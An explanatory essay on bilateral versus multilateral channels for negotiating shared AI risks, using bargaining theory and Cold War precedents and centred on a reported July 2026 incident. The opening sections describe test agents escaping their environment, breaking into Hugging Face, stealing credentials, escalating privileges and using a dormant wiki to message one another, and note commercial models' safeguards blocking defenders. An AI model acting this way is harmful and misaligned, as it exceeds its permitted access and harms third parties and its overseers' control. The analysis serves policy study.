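# Bilateral and multilateral channels for negotiating shared AI risks

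## What the two kinds of channel are, and when an AI risk is shared

Negotiations over AI risks are broadly either bilateral or multilateral. In bilateral talks, two parties negotiate alone, such as the United States and China, or a government and a company that builds AI models. In multilateral talks, many states negotiate together under common rules, as they do at the United Nations. The difference matters because AI risks often affect people who are not represented in bilateral talks. A computer intrusion in July 2026 gave governments a concrete example of this.

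### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the most capable level. In July 2026 it was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which plan and carry out their own actions on a computer. The tests took place in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

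According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide publish models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into it, using flaws in the platform and login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of the production processes that handle uploaded datasets, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

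Hugging Face was the main victim, but not the only one. The agents used a customer's account at another, unnamed service to store stolen credentials and attack code, took over an application that a different customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and damaged OpenAI's own research network. The known losses were modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face later counted five affected datasets, all connected with the test, according to Bénin Web TV's *À l'ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA qui pourrait échapper*.

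The order in which the companies discovered the breach was more troubling than the losses. Hugging Face found the intruder, told law enforcement and went public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found the same event through its alarms only on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after the FBI had heard of the breach. There had been earlier signs. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI could have prevented the harm but did not see it coming, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A risk is shared when one party's AI activity can harm others who have no say in it.

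Several governments had a stake in the incident, the United States most directly because OpenAI falls under its law. On 10 August Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter in which 29 members of the House of Representatives called the incident a possible matter of national security. Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI had any protocol for reporting such events to other developers or to foreign governments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee opened its own investigation in September.

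France took the matter to the United Nations. Its diplomats convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September, where Hugging Face's French chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival frontier developer. The European Union also had an interest, but its legal authority was limited. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a model it had never released.

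China was connected to the incident because Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. They had first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it.

Outsiders also relied on private arrangements for information. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs of May and June, for which the public has OpenAI's own account.

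### Channels, groups and forums

A bilateral channel is a standing or one-off line of negotiation between two parties. The parties may be two states, as in the planned US-China incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a dangerous AI event. They may also be a state and a developer. In the last week of July, while the breach was still under investigation, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, Axios reported. Neither the victim of the breach nor any foreign government was a party to that conversation. Any settlement reached in a bilateral channel is a direct deal, whether it is a treaty, a contract, a joint statement or an informal understanding.

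Negotiations among more than two states differ in how participants are chosen. A minilateral group is a small, selected set of states that negotiates without opening the talks to all states. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, is a familiar example. In a multilateral forum, three or more states negotiate under common rules of participation and decision. The Security Council fits this definition, although its rules give five permanent members a veto. A multilateral forum does not always produce a decision. The Council's September meeting was a briefing, with no vote and no resolution.

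Political scientists disagree about what counts as "multilateral". Robert Keohane, in *Multilateralism: An Agenda for Research* (1990), defined multilateralism as the practice of coordinating national policies in groups of three or more states. In *Multilateralism: The Anatomy of an Institution* (1992), John Ruggie argued that this definition omits the essential condition, that states coordinate according to general principles of conduct. These principles specify what is appropriate for a class of actions, regardless of who the parties are or what interests they have in the particular case.

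Ruggie's test case was German trade policy in the 1930s. Under the New Plan of 1934, the economics minister Hjalmar Schacht negotiated separate trading arrangements with many countries, and Germany bought from each partner roughly as much as that partner bought from Germany. Ruggie classed this system as bilateral, even though it involved easily enough states to meet Keohane's test, because nothing Germany conceded to one partner carried over to the next. He contrasted it with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. Countries often negotiated tariffs in pairs under that agreement too, but the most-favoured-nation rule extended a cut granted to one member to all the others.

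The same difference could arise with AI. If Washington signed ten separate agreements on model testing with ten governments, each on its own terms, the result would involve eleven states but still be a set of direct deals. Ruggie's condition is the more useful of the two for shared risks. Hugging Face could not have bargained for protection in advance, because nobody, including OpenAI, knew that it would be the target. A general rule on how developers must contain their tests protects victims whom no one has yet identified, while a deal protects them only if one of the two parties thinks of them.

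### Four instruments

In any setting, the form of an agreement determines who can complain if the agreement fails. Four forms recur in AI negotiations.

| Instrument | Who can make it | What follows from breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations | The injured party can claim reparation under international law and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend or end the treaty |
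| Political commitment | Usually states, often in a joint statement | No legal claim; other parties can protest, retaliate or stop cooperating |
| Contract | A state, or one of its agencies, and a company | Either side can seek damages or terminate, under the law and before the court or arbitrator that the contract points to |
| Unilateral pledge | One state or one company, alone | For a company, mostly loss of reputation, unless some existing law makes the broken promise actionable |

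The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. The declaration is a political commitment, so no signatory can take another to court over it.

OpenAI made a unilateral pledge in September 2026, after confirming that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki. It promised a framework for disclosing such incidents within weeks. OpenAI chooses what the framework will cover and can rewrite it later. TNW compares the pledge with the AI Act, which has gaps but which OpenAI cannot amend. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

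Unlike a company, a state can bind itself under international law by making a public statement on its own, if it intends to be bound. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding because France had intended to be bound by them.

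A company cannot make a treaty either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty, for its purposes, as a written agreement between states under international law. The International Court of Justice had already considered whether a government's contract with a foreign company could also count as an agreement between states. In 1933 Iran granted an oil concession to the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, after the League of Nations had helped to settle a dispute between Iran and Britain over the company's position. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued before the court that the concession was also an agreement between the two governments. In 1952 the court found that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, to which Britain was not a party, and concluded that it had no jurisdiction.

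Suppose OpenAI agreed with a US agency to seal its test environments. Australia could not invoke that agreement if an agent escaped into an Australian system. The agreement would create no US obligation to Australia, and it would not bind OpenAI's competitors. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, which publishes them, but no such rule covers contracts, so the public might never see the text of the agreement. Some state contracts provide for international arbitration of disputes, and investment treaties sometimes let a foreign company sue its host government. These arrangements protect the company or the state that signed, not a third country.

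A treaty between two states is legally binding on them, but under the Vienna Convention it creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. A US-China treaty on AI could include a benefit for other countries, but it could not bind a developer in a third country whose government had not consented.

### How far a risk reaches

Some harm affects only the parties to an arrangement, so it isn't a shared risk. On 4 July, a few days before the break-in, OpenAI's agents overloaded and crashed the company's internal copy of Artifactory, a software-storage product from the firm JFrog. The outage affected OpenAI and at most JFrog, and an ordinary contract can divide such a loss between customer and supplier. But the flaws the agents had found in Artifactory created a shared risk, because other firms run the same product. OpenAI reported a first flaw to JFrog on 6 July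 and later worked with it on patches. The House members still wanted to know whether other users of the affected software remained exposed.

Other harm spills over into third countries. The German wiki is a mild example. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied the dormant site for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. According to TNW, they stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Australia's prime minister made a more serious complaint on the day of the Security Council meeting, saying that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files. Spillovers like these have one identifiable source, so a single deal with that source could reduce them for everyone. But the negotiator would need a reason to care about the wiki's owner or the Australian ministry, and the government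 with the most legal power over OpenAI is accountable to neither.

The hardest risks to negotiate over are those that any one careless developer can create for everyone. In a September 2026 essay quoted in Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". His company builds such systems, and his forecast describes something far larger than the July incident. The date may well be wrong. But if agents do become that capable, a single leaking test environment would be enough, so safety would depend on the least careful developer, wherever it was, and agreements with only the careful ones would not help.

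Other governments would also struggle to know whom to watch. A small number of OpenAI staff had the prototype behind the July intrusion, and there was no release date for a regulator to wait for. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the general point to the Security Council, describing a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express's report *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

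Delangue spoke for the victim, Hugging Face. According to the summary of his speech in Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), he sees the critical risk as a handful of private companies holding the most powerful systems, and his remedy includes a binding duty to publish the logs of agents that escape. Goodtech is sympathetic to open software and presents the incident as a defeat for closed models. In its own disclosure in July, Hugging Face had drawn the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The company added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

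The disagreement affects what a deal should contain. Two governments worried about careless or malicious users might agree to restrict open-weight models. If that agreement had been in force in July, Hugging Face might not have had the model it used to work out what the agents had done.

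## What bargaining theory predicts about two parties and many

Two governments that agree to restrict open-weight models have little reason to consider the interests of a company like Hugging Face. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, explains why this is normal rather than an oversight. It also suggests that two parties will often reach agreement when twenty cannot.

### How two parties split a deal

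Suppose a government wants access to a developer's latest model, and the developer wants the government as a customer. A deal would be worth 10 to them together (the numbers here are invented). Each side's disagreement outcome, which is what it gets if the talks fail, is worth 2, because the government could buy a weaker model and the developer has other customers. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 6 over the combined 4 they would get without it.

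The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed a rule for dividing such a surplus. Each side gets its disagreement outcome plus half of what is left:

A's share = a + (V − a − b) / 2

Here V is the joint value of the deal, and a and b are the disagreement outcomes of sides A and B. In the example each side gets 2 + 3 = 5.

Nash derived the equal split from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The parties waste nothing, and identical parties get identical shares. The settlement also stays the same if a party measures its gains on a different scale, or if an option that nobody would have chosen is removed. The only settlement that meets all four conditions maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement outcomes. When the parties can divide the value freely, each side gets half the surplus.

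Now suppose the government threatens to bar the developer from all public contracts if the talks fail, which lowers the developer's disagreement outcome from 2 to −4. The surplus grows to 12 because failure has become worse. Each side gets its disagreement outcome plus half the surplus, so the government gets 8 and the developer gets 2. The deal is still worth 10, but the threat has moved 3 from the developer to the government.

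Carrying out a threat usually also hurts the side that made it. If the ban would deprive the government of a model it relies on, lowering its own disagreement outcome from 2 to −1, the split is 6.5 to 3.5. The developer must also believe the threat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes the related point that the more powerful side on an issue is the one that loses less from having no agreement. By that definition, a small company or state can be the stronger party if it would lose less than the other side without a deal.

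Pressure is a deadline, threat or incident that makes failure to agree worse for at least one party. It can change how the parties split the gains, and it can also make a deal possible. If the two sides would get 6 and 5 without a deal, a deal worth 10 in total would leave at least one of them worse off, so they won't sign. If an incident lowers each of those figures by 2, the same deal is worth 3 more than no deal.

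These calculations give no weight to outsiders. Suppose the deal worth 10 exposes third countries to a loss of 3, while a more careful version is worth 9 and exposes them to none. Counting everyone, the careful version is better, 9 against 7. But both negotiators prefer the original deal, because the careful version gives them 4.5 each instead of 5 without the threat, and 7.5 and 1.5 instead of 8 and 2 with it. Outsiders can change the result only if they can alter the parties' payoffs, for example by offering them something, by retaliating, or by having friends among one party's voters.

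Parties can also widen a deal through issue linkage, which means trading a concession on one subject for a concession on another. Suppose a safety commitment by country B would leave B worse off by 3 and country A better off by 5, while looser export controls on chips would leave A worse off by 2 and B better off by 4. Neither country has a reason to make its concession alone, but trading them leaves A better off by 3 and B by 1. The safety commitment then depends on the chip concession, so a later quarrel over chips can undo it.

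### Why a deal holds, and why a long future delays it

No court will enforce most agreements between states, so a deal has to be worth keeping. Suppose two governments promise to make their developers run dangerous tests only in sealed environments. Sealing takes time and money, and each government would gain by secretly exempting its own developers while the other complied. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with three payoffs per round. T, the temptation, goes to a party that cheats while the other complies. R, the reward, goes to each when both comply. P, the punishment, goes to each when neither does. T is larger than R, which is larger than P.

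The last ingredient is the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight a party puts on the next round compared with the present one, and it is lower if the party is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose that after any cheating both sides stop complying for good. A party that always complies gets R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and then P for ever, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying pays when

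δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If the two parties could hurt each other more, so that P fell to −3, the threshold would drop to 0.25. A greater ability to retaliate makes a deal easier to keep. With shared risks, though, if retaliating means going back to unsealed tests, the threat that sustains the deal also endangers people outside it.

The formula assumes that each side detects the other's cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and the threshold of 0.5 rises to about 0.71 for two rounds and 0.84 for four. Fearon derives a condition of the same form in continuous time, in which the discount factor covers the time needed to detect a breach and respond. This is why negotiators care so much about verification, or checking that another party keeps its commitments. OpenAI's agents occupied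 a disused German wiki for two months even though OpenAI was not trying to hide them from a treaty partner, which suggests that a deliberately hidden breach could take longer to detect.

Many scholars of the 1980s concluded from this arithmetic that cooperation should be easier when parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they care more about future rounds. Fearon agrees that this helps with enforcement but objects that enforcement is only half of the problem. Two governments have to choose a deal before they can keep it, and there are nearly always several that both prefer to no deal but rank differently.

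His model has two feasible deals, x and y. One party gets x or y per year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other gets 1 − x or 1 − y, so the first prefers x and the second prefers y. Each holds out for its favourite, and whoever gives in first accepts the worse deal. While they wait, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. In the equilibria where delay occurs, the expected wait is

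(x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

where r is the rate at which both discount the future, so a low r means a long view. Fearon gives an example with x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10% a year. The expected wait is one year, and the chance of settling within a year is about 63%. Halve the discount rate to 5% and the expected wait doubles to two years, because a better deal that lasts is worth fighting over for longer. Double both costs of delay instead and the wait falls to six months.

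Those figures come from the least efficient equilibrium, and in others the parties settle sooner. The result also depends on there being only two possible deals. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer when negotiators can propose any compromise in between. But his historical evidence fits the result, and it suggests that deadlines work when negotiators cannot move them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, deadlines that the negotiators set for themselves achieved little. The key concessions came just before the US executive's authority from Congress expired.

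The model also suggests that a narrow, short-lived arrangement is easier to agree on than a permanent one. Two governments might settle quickly on how to handle a particular escaped agent and then argue for years over a standing rule for all such agents, because they expect the rule to last.

Fearon also warns that a good record of compliance with signed agreements may show only that states pick problems they can check. When parties think nobody could monitor a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not talk at all. Washington and Moscow argued for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, largely about inspections on Soviet soil. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban that still allowed underground tests, because each could detect violations without inspectors on the other's territory.

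### What changes when more parties join

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of why large groups struggle to act together. A defensive tool might cost 3 to build and bring benefits worth 10 in total, shared equally. In a group of two, each member gains 5, so either would build it alone. In a group of twenty, each gains 0.5, so nobody will build it, although the group as a whole would gain 7. Each waits for someone else to pay, which economists call free riding. Olson's exception is a group with one very large member. If one of the twenty receives 40% of the benefit, worth 4, it will build the tool alone, and the other nineteen will use it for free.

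Kenneth Oye found in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that as more players join a repeated game, common terms become harder to identify, cheating becomes more likely and harder to spot, and punishment becomes clumsy. If two governments have promised to seal their tests, either can answer a breach by unsealing its own. If one of twenty governments breaks the promise, the other nineteen can't retaliate that way without endangering each other. They would need a separate penalty, such as a trade measure, and each would prefer to free ride and let another member bear the cost.

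Yet some large institutions work. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), Miles Kahler replied to the pessimists that postwar institutions had coped with their size because a few great powers did much of the bargaining inside them. This small core made agreements possible, which the wider membership then extended to more countries. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism". Its early examples include the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering.

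The founding of the postwar monetary system shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British delegation at Bretton Woods in 1944, complained that twenty-one of the invited countries had nothing to contribute and called the gathering the "most monstrous monkey-house assembled for years". By his account, the real negotiation was between Britain and the United States, and the other countries could only accept or reject the text. So a forum with many members can reach agreement through two of them, but taking part doesn't guarantee that the text will reflect the other members' interests.

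Having more parties can also speed up negotiations. Fearon points out that a party that holds out in multilateral talks risks the others settling without it. During the negotiations on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own whenever talks with Britain stalled. The threat works only on states that the others can do without. It also fails in a forum that requires consensus, because any participant can block a result there. The others would have to leave the forum to settle without the holdout.

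### Separate deals or one treaty

A state that wants others to accept a rule can negotiate with each separately or offer them all the same treaty. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier, 2014) treats the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of waste.

In another invented example, four states would need concessions worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 to accept a safety rule. A treaty that gives everyone the same terms has to offer each state 10, or 40 in all, although the first three would have accepted far less. Four separate deals would cost 16. Thompson and Verdier call the excess, here 24, the member surplus. They weigh it against transaction costs, the expense of drafting, negotiating and policing each agreement. The table shows the founder's total cost when each agreement costs 2 to negotiate and maintain, and when it costs 9.

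| Arrangement | Concessions | Agreements | Total at 2 per agreement | Total at 9 per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all four | 40 | 1 | 42 | 49 |
| Four separate deals | 16 | 4 | 24 | 52 |
| A treaty for the first three, a separate deal for the fourth | 19 | 2 | 23 | 37 |

Separate deals work better than the single treaty when transaction costs are low, and worse when they are high. Here, a mixture of the two works better than either alone, as Thompson and Verdier predict when transaction costs and the member surplus are both high. They find this mixture in trade and climate policy, whereas states handle foreign investment through more than 2,700 bilateral treaties and human rights mainly through multilateral ones.

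Transaction costs rise quickly if every pair of states needs its own agreement. Twenty states would have to negotiate 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2) instead of one treaty. Thompson and Verdier give the example of 100 countries, which form 4,950 pairs. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, counts 18,336 pairs among the United Nations' then 192 members. These totals overstate the burden when one state is party to every agreement. The United States could reach nineteen other states with nineteen agreements, but these would create no obligations among the nineteen.

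Tailored deals also require the founder to know the least each state would accept. Otherwise, every state has reason to claim that it needs as much as the most expensive one. All four states in the example would ask for 10, so the founder would pay 40 and also have to finance four sets of talks. A uniform treaty is cheaper under that kind of uncertainty.

In AI, the costs of a safety rule differ enormously between countries with frontier developers and those without, breaches are hard to see, and the harm crosses borders. By Thompson and Verdier's account, this should produce a patchwork of treaties and side deals that leaves out many states. A treaty's founder excludes the states that are most expensive to attract, and in AI these would probably be the ones with the leading developers, whose participation matters most. Thompson and Verdier observe a similar gap in climate policy, where the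 two largest emitters had no binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol because China counted as a developing country and the United States never ratified.

Blum's legal analysis bases the choice on the kind of problem the parties face. If they only need a common standard, such as a radio frequency or a code for pilots, a treaty open to all is efficient and nobody gains by breaking it. If each would gain by cheating, two parties can negotiate, monitor and punish more easily than many can, though free riders may still make a wider agreement necessary. If the matter concerns only a few states, as with a shared river, she would include only those states. She also observes that governments share intelligence mostly in pairs, because bilateral channels allow secrecy that multilateral ones do not.

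The deciding criterion for shared risks is her remaining one, the effect on outsiders. In 1959 Egypt and Sudan signed a treaty dividing the Nile's waters between them, which took no account of the eight other countries on the river. That treaty and other early agreements were still obstacles to a wider accord when Blum was writing. By contrast, the arms reductions that Washington and Moscow agreed to during the Cold War made third countries safer, though those countries had no part in the talks. The two superpowers held most of the weapons, so a deal that made them safer also protected others.

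Blum doesn't conclude that everyone affected should take part. Nearly every state has some interest in nearly every agreement, and participants with little to contribute can hold up the talks to get unrelated favours. A state can also bargain down the terms of a multilateral treaty and then stay out, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court. This can't happen in a two-party deal, which exists only if both accept it. Two parties can also revise their terms more easily, which matters for a technology that changes every few months, but this also makes it easier for a stronger party to reopen a bargain it no longer likes.

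Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs are more suspicious of separate deals. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) they argue that powerful states deliberately keep international law fragmented by preferring narrow agreements to broad ones and one-off negotiations to standing bodies, and by moving to a new venue when weaker states gain influence in the old one. This leaves weaker states with no place to form coalitions and trade support across subjects. According to *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, the United States after 1945 defined multilateralism partly by its opposition to bilateral arrangements that were thought to increase the leverage of the powerful over the weak.

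Thompson and Verdier object that powerful states often let weak ones negotiate as a group, which they would never do if dividing them always worked to their advantage. They concede that a credible threat to negotiate bilaterally can shift the terms of a multilateral treaty in favour of the strong. Blum adds that a weak state sometimes does better alone. The United States, for example, may open its market further to Morocco than it would if it had to make the same offer to everyone. But she also cites free trade agreements in which the United States obtained stricter protection for drug patents than world trade rules require, which reduced access to affordable medicines in the other country.

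The two accounts can be reconciled, since one explains the drawbacks of separate deals and the other explains who gains from them. For shared risks, both leave out the most exposed party. Morocco negotiated its own terms, but a country harmed by someone else's escaped AI agent may have had no terms to negotiate.

### How much of a risk a two-party deal covers

Whether outsiders benefit from a direct deal depends heavily on how the danger is spread. Call a country a host if companies there build AI that could cause a serious incident abroad, and let pᵢ be the chance that host i is the source of one in a given year. If the hosts' chances are independent, the chance of at least one incident anywhere is

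P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The product is the chance that every host gets through the year safely. The percentages that follow are invented.

| Five hosts | Before the deal | After two of them cut their risk to a quarter | If those two cut it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: two at 4%, three at 0.5% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Spread out: all five at 2% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

In the concentrated case, the deal cuts the risk from each of the two riskiest hosts from 4% to 1%, which removes more than three fifths of the total risk. In the spread-out case, the same proportional cut takes two hosts from 2% to 0.5% each and removes less than a third of the total. Even if both signatories eliminated their own risk, 5.9% would remain. The Cold War arms deals fit the concentrated case, but AI may be moving away from it as capable open-weight models spread.

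Independence is a strong assumption, because hosts that run the same flawed software may fail in the same year, as users of JFrog's Artifactory might have done in July. In the extreme case where an incident in any host always coincides with one in the riskiest hosts, the starting risk in the concentrated example is only 4%, but a bad year brings several incidents at once. If incidents never coincide, the starting risk is 9.5%, the sum of the five hosts' risks.

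A worse problem is that the deal may raise the risk in countries that did not sign it. Developers might move their dangerous tests abroad, or rivals might speed up while the signatories slow down. Suppose the three small hosts in the concentrated example each rise from 0.5% to 2%. The total after the deal is then 7.8% instead of 3.5%, which erases most of the improvement from the original 9.2%. The deal could also lower the risk in other countries, if the two signatories develop safer methods and others copy them. The formula does not predict which will happen, and the negotiators probably can't either.

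### Five conditions that favour direct deals

According to the theory, two parties should find it easier to reach and keep a direct deal under five conditions, each of which could turn out to be wrong. Only the first condition has much to do with protecting outsiders, so a deal can meet the other four without reducing a shared risk.

1. A few actors hold most of the risk. Their own restraint then makes a visible difference, so they have a reason to negotiate without waiting for others. Frequent direct deals over dangers that come from many small actors would count against this.
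2. Delay is costly for at least one side. Agreements should cluster around incidents and around deadlines that the negotiators cannot move. If they come just as often in quiet periods, pressure matters less than Nash's and Fearon's models imply.
3. The parties have side issues to trade. Concessions on tariffs, chips or contracts should then appear at about the same time as concessions on safety. The link to two-party talks is disputed, because Thompson and Verdier think that a large negotiation offers more possible trades. A multilateral forum that regularly produced such packages would support them.
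4. The subject calls for confidentiality. Governments and companies should choose a bilateral channel when they would have to reveal weaknesses, intelligence or trade secrets. If they reveal the same things in larger groups, secrecy is not what draws them to it.
5. Each side can retaliate against the other. Deals should last where both can impose a cost for a breach, and fray where only one can. A lasting deal between a strong party and one with no means of hitting back would be evidence against the condition, unless a court or some other outside body enforced it.

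## Earlier two-party deals whose results are known

Washington has made direct deals with Moscow and Beijing over dangers other than AI for more than sixty years. Some are old enough that we can tell whether the parties kept them and whether any other country benefited.

### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders bargained over nuclear war in messages that took hours to send and translate. Both governments had already proposed a direct line that year, Washington in April and Moscow in July, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Under both proposals, the line would also have connected the UN Secretary-General. But each proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate the line from the rest of the plan.

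After the crisis, the two governments were willing to agree on the line separately from other measures. In December 1962 the United States proposed a list of measures that they could adopt together or one at a time, and six months later they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). It provided for a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side would write in its own language. The annex specified how they would divide the cost of each section of cable. The line connected only the two governments, as the negotiators had dropped the Secretary-General from the plan.

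Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow "a limited but practical step". It was also easy to comply with, because each government only had to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its own leader, and neither could gain by cheating. In Blum's classification, the agreement is closer to a shared radio frequency than to an arms limit. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to prevent Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again during the war of 1973. Nobody can show that it prevented a wider war, but the two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, which suggests that they valued it.

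The arrangement spread through further two-party deals but never became a common system. France set up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967. Other countries benefited mainly because a nuclear war would have harmed them too.

### What counts as an AI incident

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced a US-China line for AI incidents before the September 2026 summit. The 1963 hotline is an obvious model for such a channel. One objection is that both sides in 1963 knew what a nuclear incident was, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident. It might mean an agent leaving its test environment, the theft of a model's parameters, or a model helping someone to make a pathogen.

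The lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident is a weaker objection to a simple line of communication than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not define an incident in 1963 either. Their memorandum reserves the link for "time of emergency" without defining the term. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that the two sides did not need to list every situation in advance. They gave one example, a military crisis that seemed to threaten either country directly and was moving too fast for normal diplomacy, and added that using the line for other matters would not make it less effective. The United States and China could open an AI line on the same terms.

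The objection applies much more strongly to a duty to warn. In 1971, alongside the first upgrade of the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They could define that duty because a detonation is a distinct physical event, and they could expect to fulfil it because the weapons were their own.

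Neither condition holds for AI. Even if a treaty had required the US government to report dangerous AI events, the government could not have passed on the warning signs of June 2026, because the OpenAI staff who saw them did not treat them as an emergency. OpenAI found the July intrusion a week after it ended, and until then the government probably couldn't have told anyone that the agents were American.

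Governments could choose a narrower trigger, such as an agent running code on computers its developer has no permission to use. That would cover the July intrusion and exclude most disputes about chatbots. But the developer would have to notice the event and report it quickly to its own government, so the duty between states would depend on a domestic reporting duty.

A warning about AI may also be hard to believe. In 1967 Moscow could check what Washington told it against what Soviet ships saw in the Mediterranean. If a government reports that one of its country's AI agents broke into a foreign network by accident, the recipient has little to check the report against, and a government covering up a deliberate attack would say the same thing. A hotline would therefore probably need to carry technical evidence, such as logs, which developers may not want to share with a rival state.

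The hotline protected outsiders by helping to prevent a war between the two parties. When an AI agent escapes, however, an outsider may be the one who needs to be called. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have reached the owner of the German wiki or the Australian government in the summer of 2026.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The hotline could not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, and China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to prevent further spread, but they couldn't make one by themselves because it required other countries to give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

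The United States and the Soviet Union settled the hardest question about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in private, although they jointly chaired a multilateral forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which included eight states from outside both military blocs. Each had put forward its own draft treaty in 1965. The main dispute was over NATO, because Moscow wanted to rule out any arrangement giving West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

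The other states then set about amending the text.

| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Treaty opened for signature, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | An intention stated in the preamble | A binding duty to negotiate in good faith, with no list of measures and no date |
| Civilian nuclear technology | A right to develop it and exchange information | Also a duty on states that can help others to do so |
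| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a conference would decide on extension |
| Inspections | Blank | Compulsory for non-nuclear states only |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Nothing | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |

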